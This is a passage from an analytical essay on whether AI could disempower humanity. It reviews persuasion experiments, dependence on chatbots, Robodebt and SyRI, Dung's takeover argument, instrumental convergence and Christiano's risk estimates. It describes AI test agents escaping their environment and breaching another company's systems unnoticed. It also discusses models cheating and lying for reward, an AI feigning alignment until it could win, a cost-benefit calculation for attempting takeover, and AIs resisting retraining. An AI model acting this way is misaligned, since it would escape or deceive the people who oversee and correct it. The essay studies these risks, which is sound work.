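| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research and some practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them study the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The proposals a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

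The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the elite debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. An AI limited to human length and speed did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

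In the fourth experiment, an AI competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, they gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

Most of these effects wore off. When the researchers asked about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk to a stranger, and people who would avoid such a conversation may react differently.

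Other experiments have had mixed results. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a study in which 572 participants decided how much of a real £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT and others with another person. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed their donations. This result is compatible with that of the Save the Children experiment, because the AI there had instructions to raise money and much less money was at stake.

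*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is a closer test of the fear that a trusted assistant might quietly change its users' politics. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

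Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political debate. Their result depends on both how often the policy came up and how well the chatbot argued when it did. A covert campaign might therefore be more effective on a subject that people raise every day, such as their health or their job. The experiment also covered only one policy and one chatbot, while a company that altered a popular assistant could reach hundreds of millions of people on many subjects. An average shift of 1 point can decide a close vote, though the company would have to keep the alteration secret.

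There is little sign so far that AI persuasion has changed election results. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the power seen in studies has not carried over to the real world. The US midterms of November 2026 fit that view. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* the midterms reports that spending on AI-generated political advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million. Republicans sponsored most of the advertisements, but the Democrats won by a landslide, as many polls had predicted. Covert foreign accounts had trouble finding an audience. The midterms are weak evidence about chatbots, because the advertisements were not interactive, and nobody knows how the vote would have gone without them.

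Being open to persuasion is also different from being controlled. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which deceives them. A person who changes their mind after hearing a good argument still decides what they believe. Hackenburg's participants were in a weaker position because, although they could reject any claim, they could seldom tell which ones to reject.

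### Dependence and lost skill

An experiment lasting a few weeks can measure a change of opinion, but dependence may take years to develop. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of dependence in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered in a given situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. This definition is much narrower than the gradual disempowerment of humanity, because it concerns one person in one situation.

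Chat transcripts rarely reveal what someone truly values, so the team mainly measured the potential for such harm. A language model rated each relevant conversation on a four-step scale from none to severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, for example when the chatbot confirmed a delusion, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. The team also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 percent. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

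About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Over 50 or 100 exchanges, some users asked the chatbot for the exact wording of romantic messages, and they apparently sent what it wrote. A few users called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. The team calculated that 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

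Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favorably than average. This supports part of the third premise, that people do not refuse, since some evidently like handing over their judgment. But ratings reflect how people feel at the time, and some who sent messages the chatbot had written later regretted it. The proportion of such potentially harmful conversations among those rated also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The team could not determine why, but a change in who submitted ratings might explain it.

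Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. This gave the team access to the data, but the company has an interest in the findings. The rating model, another version of Claude, came within one step of human raters more than 95 percent of the time, a lenient test on a scale with only four steps. The team also analysed each conversation separately, so they could not see whether a person's reliance deepened over months.

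Sharma and colleagues do not count every lost skill as a loss of power. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation can still go where they want. The loss is more serious when people need the skill to check the machine or manage without it, as in medicine.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors' own performance declines after they have worked with AI. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. They counted how often doctors working without the software found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the centres introduced it, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 unassisted procedures. In the three months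 afterwards, the rate was 22.4 percent in 648 unassisted procedures.

A fall of six percentage points in three months would be alarming if the software had caused it. But the researchers did not assign patients or doctors at random, so the season or a change in the patients could explain some of the fall. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of six doctors and found better results among those who had trained with AI, though the sample is too small to settle much. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, describes the evidence on both improvement and deskilling as scarce.

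The software may make experienced doctors less attentive while helping beginners learn faster. If so, a hospital could protect its doctors' skills by scheduling regular work without AI. The Polish doctors could still do colonoscopies without the software, though perhaps less well, so they had not become wholly dependent on it.

### Robodebt and SyRI

People cannot ignore a debt to the state as they can a post or a chatbot. In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. According to *'Crude and cruel'* in The Daily Aus, the system compared the income that recipients had reported each fortnight with the annual income on their tax returns. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system issued a debt notice without human oversight.

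The error was in a step called income averaging, which spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then received benefits for the other half and truthfully reported no earnings. Averaging would convert the total of A$26,000 into A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the student would appear to have concealed A$13,000 while on benefits. An expert who wrote a report for the later inquiry pointed out in The Conversation that many recipients, especially students and people without full-time jobs, do not have stable earnings all year.

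The government claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 people. Some people died by suicide after receiving debt notices, and their mothers later gave evidence to the inquiry.

APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from Australia's banking regulator, dates heavy public criticism of the scheme to the end of 2016, yet the government continued it until November 2019. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that oversight agencies held several inquiries during those years, and that a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases. So a person who appealed might escape a debt while the system kept sending the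 same kind of notice to others.

In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, and late that year the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. The government closed it in 2020 and settled with its victims for A$1.2 billion. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, began work in 2022, after the scheme had closed, and established who had been responsible. It heard 115 witnesses, some of whom described officials ignoring advice that the scheme might be illegal. In the preface to its 2023 report, which Tasmanian Times reprinted, Commissioner Catherine Holmes found it remarkable how little interest there had been in the scheme's legality.

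Robodebt did not need artificial intelligence, since a clerk could have done the same arithmetic. Its authority was harsh but delegated, because ministers and officials could have stopped the notices at any time. The same is true of a risk score that binds judges in bail cases, whose authority is also delegated.

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined large amounts of personal data to detect possible fraud involving benefits, allowances and taxes. It produced warnings about people, whereas Robodebt notices were demands for money. The government used SyRI in so-called problem neighbourhoods, where, according to Nazir's *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, there was a substantial risk of discrimination against poor people and immigrants.

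Seven parties, including a Dutch committee of human rights lawyers, took the state to court. Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, submitted a brief criticising the system, according to the American Society of International Law. On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. The judges decided that the state's interest in finding fraud did not justify the intrusion into people's privacy, according to ESCR-Net, a network of human rights organisations. They ordered the government to stop using the system.

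### What it takes to overrule a system

In both countries, human institutions overruled an automated system that the people it affected could not overrule themselves. These cases show that some algorithms with power over citizens do not have final authority. They are not a fair sample, however, because a harmful scheme that nobody challenges produces no judgment or inquiry. Researchers are therefore much more likely to hear about the schemes that people managed to stop.

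The experiments have a similar bias. Researchers can randomly assign people to an algorithm only if they can also take it away again, which rules out any system that no human could overrule. The experiments therefore could not find an algorithm with final authority, even if one existed elsewhere. In Sienicki and Sienicki's notation, they measure small changes in *H*, the influence people have now, but do not estimate *Q*, the probability that people will avoid losing that influence permanently.

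Experiments that compare individuals can also miss effects on a whole society. If a feed changes which candidates parties select or which stories newspapers cover, it changes politics for people who never use it, including the control group, so the experiment would underestimate the feed's influence. Experiments could also overestimate influence, since rival campaigns with equally persuasive chatbots might largely cancel each other out.

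The two welfare systems were fairly easy to stop once a court had ruled against them. Robodebt's method was simple enough to check by hand. SyRI was much harder to inspect, and the judges gave its lack of transparency as one reason for stopping it. A court can therefore overrule a system it does not understand, provided the government obeys and can manage without the system. The Netherlands could still look for benefit fraud in other ways after it switched SyRI off. If an agency had dismissed everyone who could assess a claim, the same order might have stopped the benefits as well, which would have given judges a strong reason not to issue it.

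## Whether a more capable AI would take power and could be stopped

Courts could stop SyRI and Robodebt partly because neither system did anything to keep itself running, such as hiding from auditors or moving to another computer. People who fear a takeover expect that some future AI will do such things and outmatch the people trying to stop it. Their argument is about what AI could become, so the small effects of today's feeds and chatbots are little evidence against it.

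The philosopher Leonard Dung has set out the argument in an unusually explicit form. Dung concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and relies on five premises:

1. By 2100, humanity will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering it.
2. If humanity can build such AI, someone will.
3. If people build such AI, some of it will be misaligned.
4. If misaligned AI of this kind exists, some of it will try to disempower humanity.
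5. If it tries, it will succeed by 2100.

Dung counts extinction as a form of permanent disempowerment and considers it the most likely form. In the other form, people would live as chimpanzees do now, in conditions that depend on the plans of a more powerful species they cannot influence. Dung's conclusion therefore covers more than rule by a supreme AI, which would require people to survive.

Dung calls an AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried, just as Magnus Carlsen would beat an amateur at chess unless he chose to lose. This definition makes the last premise almost true by definition, apart from the date. Anyone who thinks humans could win such a conflict should therefore doubt the first premise, because an AI that might lose is not "capable" in Dung's sense.

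### Whether people would build it and fail to align it

Dung argues that humans control the planet because of their cognitive abilities, so an AI that surpassed them in enough important areas could take control from them. Superiority in a few fields that confer power, such as military strategy, hacking and persuasion, might be enough, even if the AI were not a superintelligence. An AI also never tires, and a company with enough computers to train one could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies. As evidence that people could build such a system, Dung pointed out in 2024 that language models had kept improving as developers made them larger. One forecast implied that the computing power available to train the largest models would grow about ten-billionfold between 2025 and 2100.

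Critics' older objection, that language models lack some essential ingredient of intelligence such as the ability to learn from little data, has become less convincing as the models have improved. A better objection is that power is relative. A gun gives its owner great power over unarmed people, but much less where everyone has one. By the time an AI could outwit today's governments, they might have equally good systems of their own, and many other AIs might have reasons to oppose a takeover. Dung replies that a larger number of powerful AIs also means more chances for one of them to be dangerous. Which effect matters more depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether people can trust the defending AIs. If developers trained all the systems by the same methods, the defending AIs might have the same faults as the attacker.

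One premise is that someone will build such AI, because companies can profit enormously from automating work and governments want military advantages. As computing gets cheaper and ideas spread, what only a few companies can do now may become possible for many. The most serious objection is that governments sometimes agree to restrict a dangerous technology, as they have with nuclear weapons. Dung thinks AI would be harder to restrict because nuclear programmes need large, visible facilities, contribute little to economic growth, and produce something that everyone knows is dangerous.

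The last of these differences could disappear if an AI did serious damage without taking over, since governments might then act. Dung accepts this but warns that a capable AI might wait until it was confident of winning, in which case no earlier damage would alert governments. The premise is a prediction about what people will choose, so even if it is very probable, it does not make a takeover strictly inevitable.

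The argument that alignment will fail somewhere rests on technical difficulties. Developers have to give an AI the right goals and also make sure that it pursues them in situations unlike those in its training. A goal can have unintended results, as when King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and his food did too. Developers now find most such faults by trial and error, which may not work for an AI capable of disempowering humanity because its first serious failure could be permanent. A misaligned AI would also have a reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it. And every developer of an AI this capable would have to align it successfully, because a single failure could be enough for a takeover.

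Optimists answer that nobody needs to list every human value, because language models learn them from human writing. Chatbots usually do what their users mean, even when a request is badly worded. Developers could also use each aligned generation of AI to help align a slightly stronger one. Dung replies that knowing what people value is different from being motivated by it. A con artist may understand a victim's hopes better than the victim's friends do. Training that rewards an AI for winning human approval can also reward it for deceiving the people who give that approval.

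### Why power is useful for almost any goal

The premise that a misaligned AI would try to disempower humanity relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help an agent achieve almost any final goal. In the standard example, an AI's only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would make more if it controlled more factories, and none if people switched it off, so disempowering people would serve its aim even if it neither disliked them nor valued power for its own sake. Dung compares this with the fate of gorillas, which declined because people wanted land, though few people wanted fewer gorillas.

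*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) follows earlier work in defining power roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. On that definition, power is unsurprisingly useful for most goals. But an attempt to seize power can fail, so the usefulness of power does not show that an AI would try to seize it.

A small calculation makes this clearer. Suppose that an AI's goal gives a value of *W* to a successful takeover, *L* to a failed one and *C* to continued cooperation with people. If *p* is the probability of success, the AI expects to do better by attempting a takeover when

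*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > (*C* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*).

Suppose that taking power is worth 100 to the AI and a failed attempt is worth 0. If cooperating with people is worth 60, the AI should attempt to take power only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. If cooperation is worth 99, the chance must be above 99 percent. But if the AI expects people to retrain it soon to stop pursuing its present goal, cooperation may be worth only 5 to it, and an attempt would be worthwhile at any chance above 5 percent.

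Whether an AI would seek power therefore depends largely on how ambitious its goal is. Bales contrasts a trading system whose goal is to make ever more money by any means with one whose goal is to advise on a single trade within the next minute. The second would gain almost nothing from ruling the world. Bales calls goals like the first system's "broadly-scoped", meaning that they extend over long periods and large scales, and thinks it is an open question whether AI systems will develop them.

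Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, raised the more basic objection while he was Meta's head of AI that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He argued that evolution gave that wish to some social species with hierarchies, including humans, chimpanzees and wolves. Orangutans are also clever but lack it because they are not social. The cleverest people are seldom in charge. Politicians often employ staff who are smarter than they are, and most of the staff do not want to replace them. LeCun expected developers to design AI that resembled such staff, so that humans would still set the agenda.

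The writer Karl von Wendt replied that an AI does not need a drive to dominate to come into conflict with people. Whenever two agents have different goals, each may get in the other's way, and the one that is better at predicting and planning will tend to prevail. LeCun therefore assumes a solution to the alignment problem, the problem of ensuring that an AI's goals do not conflict with human ones, without explaining how to solve it. Von Wendt added that an AI might win most easily by hiding that it was competing. It could be so useful that people willingly gave it more authority, as they have to some dictators who began as trusted subordinates.

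LeCun's point refutes the idea that a machine would seek power simply because it was clever, but not instrumental convergence, which doesn't assume a drive for power. Someone who dislikes fighting might still fight for the last seat in a lifeboat. But von Wendt's reply shows only that conflict is possible. A minister's adviser also has different goals from the minister, but almost never attempts a coup, because the attempt would probably fail (*p* is low) and the job is a good one (*C* is high). An AI might be in the same position, but *p* would rise as it became more capable, and *C* would depend on the goals that developers had managed to give it.

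Economists explain the rarity of war in a similar way. Fighting wastes resources that both sides could have shared, so even countries with opposed interests usually bargain. Dung responds to such comparisons by arguing that no group of humans has ever been able to disempower everyone else, and that many people who had the ability would refrain because they care about others. A misaligned AI might have the ability and no such concern for others. It is also uncertain whether training produces single-minded systems. Dung thinks current methods may well do so, while critics reply that rewards only select for certain behaviour and could leave an AI with as many competing motives as a person.

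### Whether an AI's gain would be humanity's loss

Even if AI systems acquired great power, people would not automatically lose theirs. Bales distinguishes "power-to", the capacity to do things, from "power-over", the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer gains power-to by becoming rich, and patients gain some too by becoming healthy. Instrumental convergence is a claim about power-to. It is therefore a mistake to argue that humans must lose power because AI will gain it and one party's gain is another's loss, since the premise about AI concerns power-to and the conclusion concerns power-over.

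Power-over does not always disempower anyone either. A good basketball coach decides how the players train and where they play, with their consent and for their benefit. Bales examines three ways people could lose out. They could be dominated, which Bales defines as being under illegitimate power. They could also become unable to build good lives for themselves, or lose their influence over the direction of civilization. These losses can occur separately. For example, AI systems might build a civilization across the galaxy and leave Earth to its inhabitants, who would live well but have no say in most of what happened. Bales leaves open whether this would count as disempowerment.

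An AI might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. These motives give it a reason to rule only if its abilities fall within what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", where it is strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to need their work or be threatened by their resistance. Force would also have to work better than trade. If an AI attacked people, they might retaliate with the help of their own AI systems, so it might do better to hire them.

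There is no such zone if the AI wants the resources that people need. A builder who drains a marsh harms the frogs without needing to command them. An AI with an unlimited goal could likewise take land, energy and materials until people could not live well or at all, even if they were no threat to it. This would be closer to eviction or extinction than to government. Dung expects extinction partly because an AI that did not need human labour would have little reason to keep its defeated opponents alive.

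Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems become far more capable than people and pursue unlimited goals, but that the arguments for those assumptions were speculative as of April 2024. Progress since then has made the assumption about capability much easier to believe, but it is weaker evidence that AI systems will have unlimited goals.

### The proof that no program can check every AI

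One precaution against dangerous AI is to check each system before letting it act. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that this is impossible in principle. They call a machine containable if some control strategy blocks its actions whenever there is reason to predict that they will harm humans, and allows them otherwise. Such a strategy needs a way to determine without error whether an action will cause harm.

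Their proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing proved that no program can solve it for every possible program and input. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that asked the first for a prediction about itself and then did the opposite, so the prediction would be wrong. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm-checker would also solve the halting problem:

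1. Suppose that a program called Harm can examine any program and its input and always determine correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. *T* runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* ever stops, carries out some action that harms people.
4. HaltHarm harms people if *T* stops, and harms nobody if *T* runs for ever.
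5. Give HaltHarm to the checker. If the checker predicts harm, *T* stops. If it predicts no harm, *T* never stops.

The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*. Nothing can do that, so no such checker can exist. The proof works even if nobody runs HaltHarm, because the checker only has to examine it. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on data as complex as the state of the world, and conclude that nobody can compute whether it is safe.

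The proof is correct, but it rules out only a checker that is right about every possible program, so people can still check particular ones. For example, a program that only prints one word will obviously halt. Similarly, no checker can determine for every program whether it will delete a user's files, but that doesn't show that word processors are uncontrollable. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a class of tiny programs, Turing machines with five working states, about 40 of which nobody had been able to classify as stopping or running for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases.

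A time limit also removes the obstacle. If the checker only has to determine whether a program will take some forbidden action in its first million steps on a known input, it can simulate those steps and look. This might be too slow for a large AI, and nobody can supply in advance all the data the AI will encounter in the world. These practical difficulties are serious, but they do not follow from Turing's theorem.

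The definition of containment is also more demanding than safety requires, because the checker has to let every harmless program run. A more cautious checker could refuse any program that it could not prove harmless. It would reject many harmless programs but never approve a harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues consider methods for proving that restricted kinds of program are safe, which engineers use for tasks such as train scheduling. They reject these methods for superintelligence because people will want it to work on problems such as epidemics and poverty, which would require powerful sensors and general abilities. That may be true, but it is a prediction about which risks people will accept for the benefits, and it does not show that containment is impossible in principle.

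Containment is still difficult. The proof assumes an action that counts as harming humans, but nobody has a definition of harm precise enough for a program to test. Proving that a program will never crash is much easier than proving that its economic advice will never cause a famine. Other controls do not require predicting everything an AI will do. Bostrom's list, which Alfonseca and colleagues reproduce, includes physical isolation, inferior hardware and tripwires that shut an AI down if it becomes too dangerous. Bostrom found weaknesses in all of them. For example, an isolated AI is useful only if it can communicate with people, and it might then persuade them to release it.

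### Christiano's estimate and the July incident

Dung and Bales wrote before AI systems could do much on their own. By late 2026 there was more direct evidence, which the safety researcher Paul Christiano reviewed in three lectures in Toronto that November. Christiano and Wiblin have published the lectures with an introduction. Christiano helped invent training from human feedback, the method that made modern chatbots possible. He was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he gave the lectures in a personal capacity.

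In the takeover Christiano describes, anyone trying to stop the AI systems would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He estimates that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real probability is much lower, since he does not expect developers to proceed in the very fastest way, but he thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He also says no quantitative model or set of past cases supports any particular figure, so the estimate is a personal opinion.

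In a podcast interview summarised by the blogger Zvi (2026), Christiano put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development did not slow down. These figures are compatible with the coin-flip estimate, which has no deadline and assumes development at full speed.

Two trends lie behind the estimates. The first is that AI is beginning to automate AI research, which could set off the feedback that Good called an intelligence explosion. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's view that AI advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than it had advanced in the previous decade, and that machine learning might do the same. The second is that training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat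 and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. An AI that seeks a high score has a reason to gain control of whatever does the scoring, which is a more realistic form of instrumental convergence than the paperclip example.

Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI did not notice until Hugging Face told it. In Wiblin's summary of the lectures, the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take full control. The agents also did not gain lasting authority over anyone. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher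 Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano says that this and similar events caused "very small-scale harms", but that much more powerful systems might do irreversible harm in the same way.

The incident supports the premise about misalignment, because the agents pursued their task in a way their developer neither intended nor detected. It is weaker evidence that AI systems would seek lasting power over people. Zvi takes the danger seriously but lists several ways a similar incident with a much stronger AI could end better. The AI might obtain its reward and lose interest in further control, it might decide that trying to take control was too risky, or people might notice in time. But even an AI that only wanted its reward might seek power over people who could stop it.

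Other experts see much less danger. When Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, asked about the incident, Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, called extinction by AI "a made-up risk" that owes its prominence to science fiction, and considered it about as worrying as an alien landing. The comparison is hard to accept, because people are building AI and it has already broken into a company's computers. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, a Romanian news report, gives the more moderate view of Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who expects AI to worsen cyberattacks and other serious threats but sees no credible way for it to wipe out humanity in the near future. Marcus could be right about extinction even if Christiano is right about takeover, since people might survive a takeover.

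### The dispute between Pinker and Alexander

The fullest recent exchange on these arguments began in September 2026, when the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Alexander had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI pretends to be aligned, brings great prosperity and then kills almost everyone in 2030. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined to debate on stage but stood by his opinion that most such scenarios are "preposterous".

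Pinker argues that these scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity, which rises from animals to people to AI and ends in omniscience. He says any real intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can know about the world only what observation and experiment have revealed. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, despite the philosophical difficulties, and that its successors will be more intelligent still. Different abilities also tend to improve together. Alexander cites research in which a single general factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in AI systems' scores on any given test. He also recalls a 2017 joke paper which argued that machines could never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is clearly larger than a person.

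Alexander has the stronger argument about the word "intelligence", but it does not refute Pinker's point about experiment. An AI trying to develop a new weapon might need months of laboratory work, however clever it was, and people could discover the work and stop it. But to take over, an AI would need only a sufficient advantage over its opponents, not omniscience. It could also be bad at many things if it was good enough at those that confer power.

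IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of the letter, reports that Pinker also says the paperclip scenario confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate. LeCun makes the same objection, and von Wendt's reply applies equally to both. According to the summary, Pinker concedes that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not expect AI companies to release products so recklessly. Both concessions are reasons to rely less on his earlier optimism, but neither shows that an AI would seek power.

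Pinker has long objected to how people reach such conclusions. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that they begin with a few assumptions and add "one dubious assumption after another". Because Dung numbers his premises, a critic can at least identify the dubious one, and their probabilities multiply like those of the inevitability argument. In his November reply to Alexander, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) turned to the final numbers, noting that Alexander has put the probability of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in the satirical commentary *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points".

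*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without ties to a company. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The survey shows that the fear is not confined to a fringe, but the answers are still guesses rather than measurements of the risk, and Christiano says much the same about his own estimate. Pinker's criticism has limits too, because anyone who decides how fast to develop AI has to judge the danger, and declining to estimate the risk does not make it small. Alexander's own figures also contradict the claim that subjugation is inevitable, since they imply at least a two-in-three chance that humanity avoids extinction by AI.

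Pinker and Alexander disagree less about present dangers than the tone of their exchange suggests. According to the Chinese summary, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously. He proposes careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control. Alexander also wants more safety research, along with an international agreement to slow AI development. Engineers usually make a technology safer by studying its accidents, so Pinker's approach could be enough if the first serious accident left people in control. But if Dung is right that an AI might behave well until it was sure of winning, there might be no accident to study before it took power.

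## How humans could lose control without a takeover

People could also lose control without an attack. In gradual disempowerment, companies, governments and individuals hand one task after another to AI because it does each task better or more cheaply, until people have too little influence left to take the tasks back. The AI systems need not be misaligned, since each may do exactly what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea under this name. It gives a reason why AI's growing influence would destroy people's ability to reverse it, which the argument from algorithmic influence lacked.

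### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies and governments provide much of what people want. People press for it deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. Institutions also cannot work without people, so a government that ruins its workers loses tax revenue, and one that enrages its soldiers may fall. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence protects people more than their deliberate efforts do. Its importance is easy to miss because nobody has seen a society without it.

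In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to do the rest. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work, displaced workers may have no other work to move to. In a simplified projection that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete, so workers who judged the danger by their pay would notice it late.

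People might still live well on shares, pensions or a state income while AI systems made most of the decisions about what to build and where to invest. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could not meet their basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such an ideology going without human followers. A harmless early example is Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Unrelated models can now adopt the same character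 after a few lines of prompting.

States depend on their citizens for taxes, officials and soldiers. The need for educated workers and willing soldiers gave past rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes, known as "rentier states", have less need to listen to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a government funded by AI profits. It could also use automated police, which would never refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue, but AI systems would draft and interpret laws that neither voters nor ministers could understand.

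Governments share power for reasons besides needing their citizens. Norway has collected large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, and pensioners keep their votes after they stop working. These cases show that political rights can survive when a state depends less on a particular group or tax. They are weaker evidence about a state that needs hardly anyone, because Norway's government still relies on people to count votes, staff the courts and serve in the army.

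Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the economy, culture or the state to repair one of the others can simply move the problem. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, it would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. If it regulated what AI could publish, it would gain more control over what citizens knew. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers could also spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. As people lost influence in one area, they would have fewer means of resisting losses in the others.

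A sceptic can reply that every AI will have an owner, so the owners would rule unless they lost control too. Kulveit and colleagues think the owners might lose control, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise closely. But owners have an interest in supervising the systems that make them powerful, so the argument needs a reason why they would stop.

### The delegation dilemma

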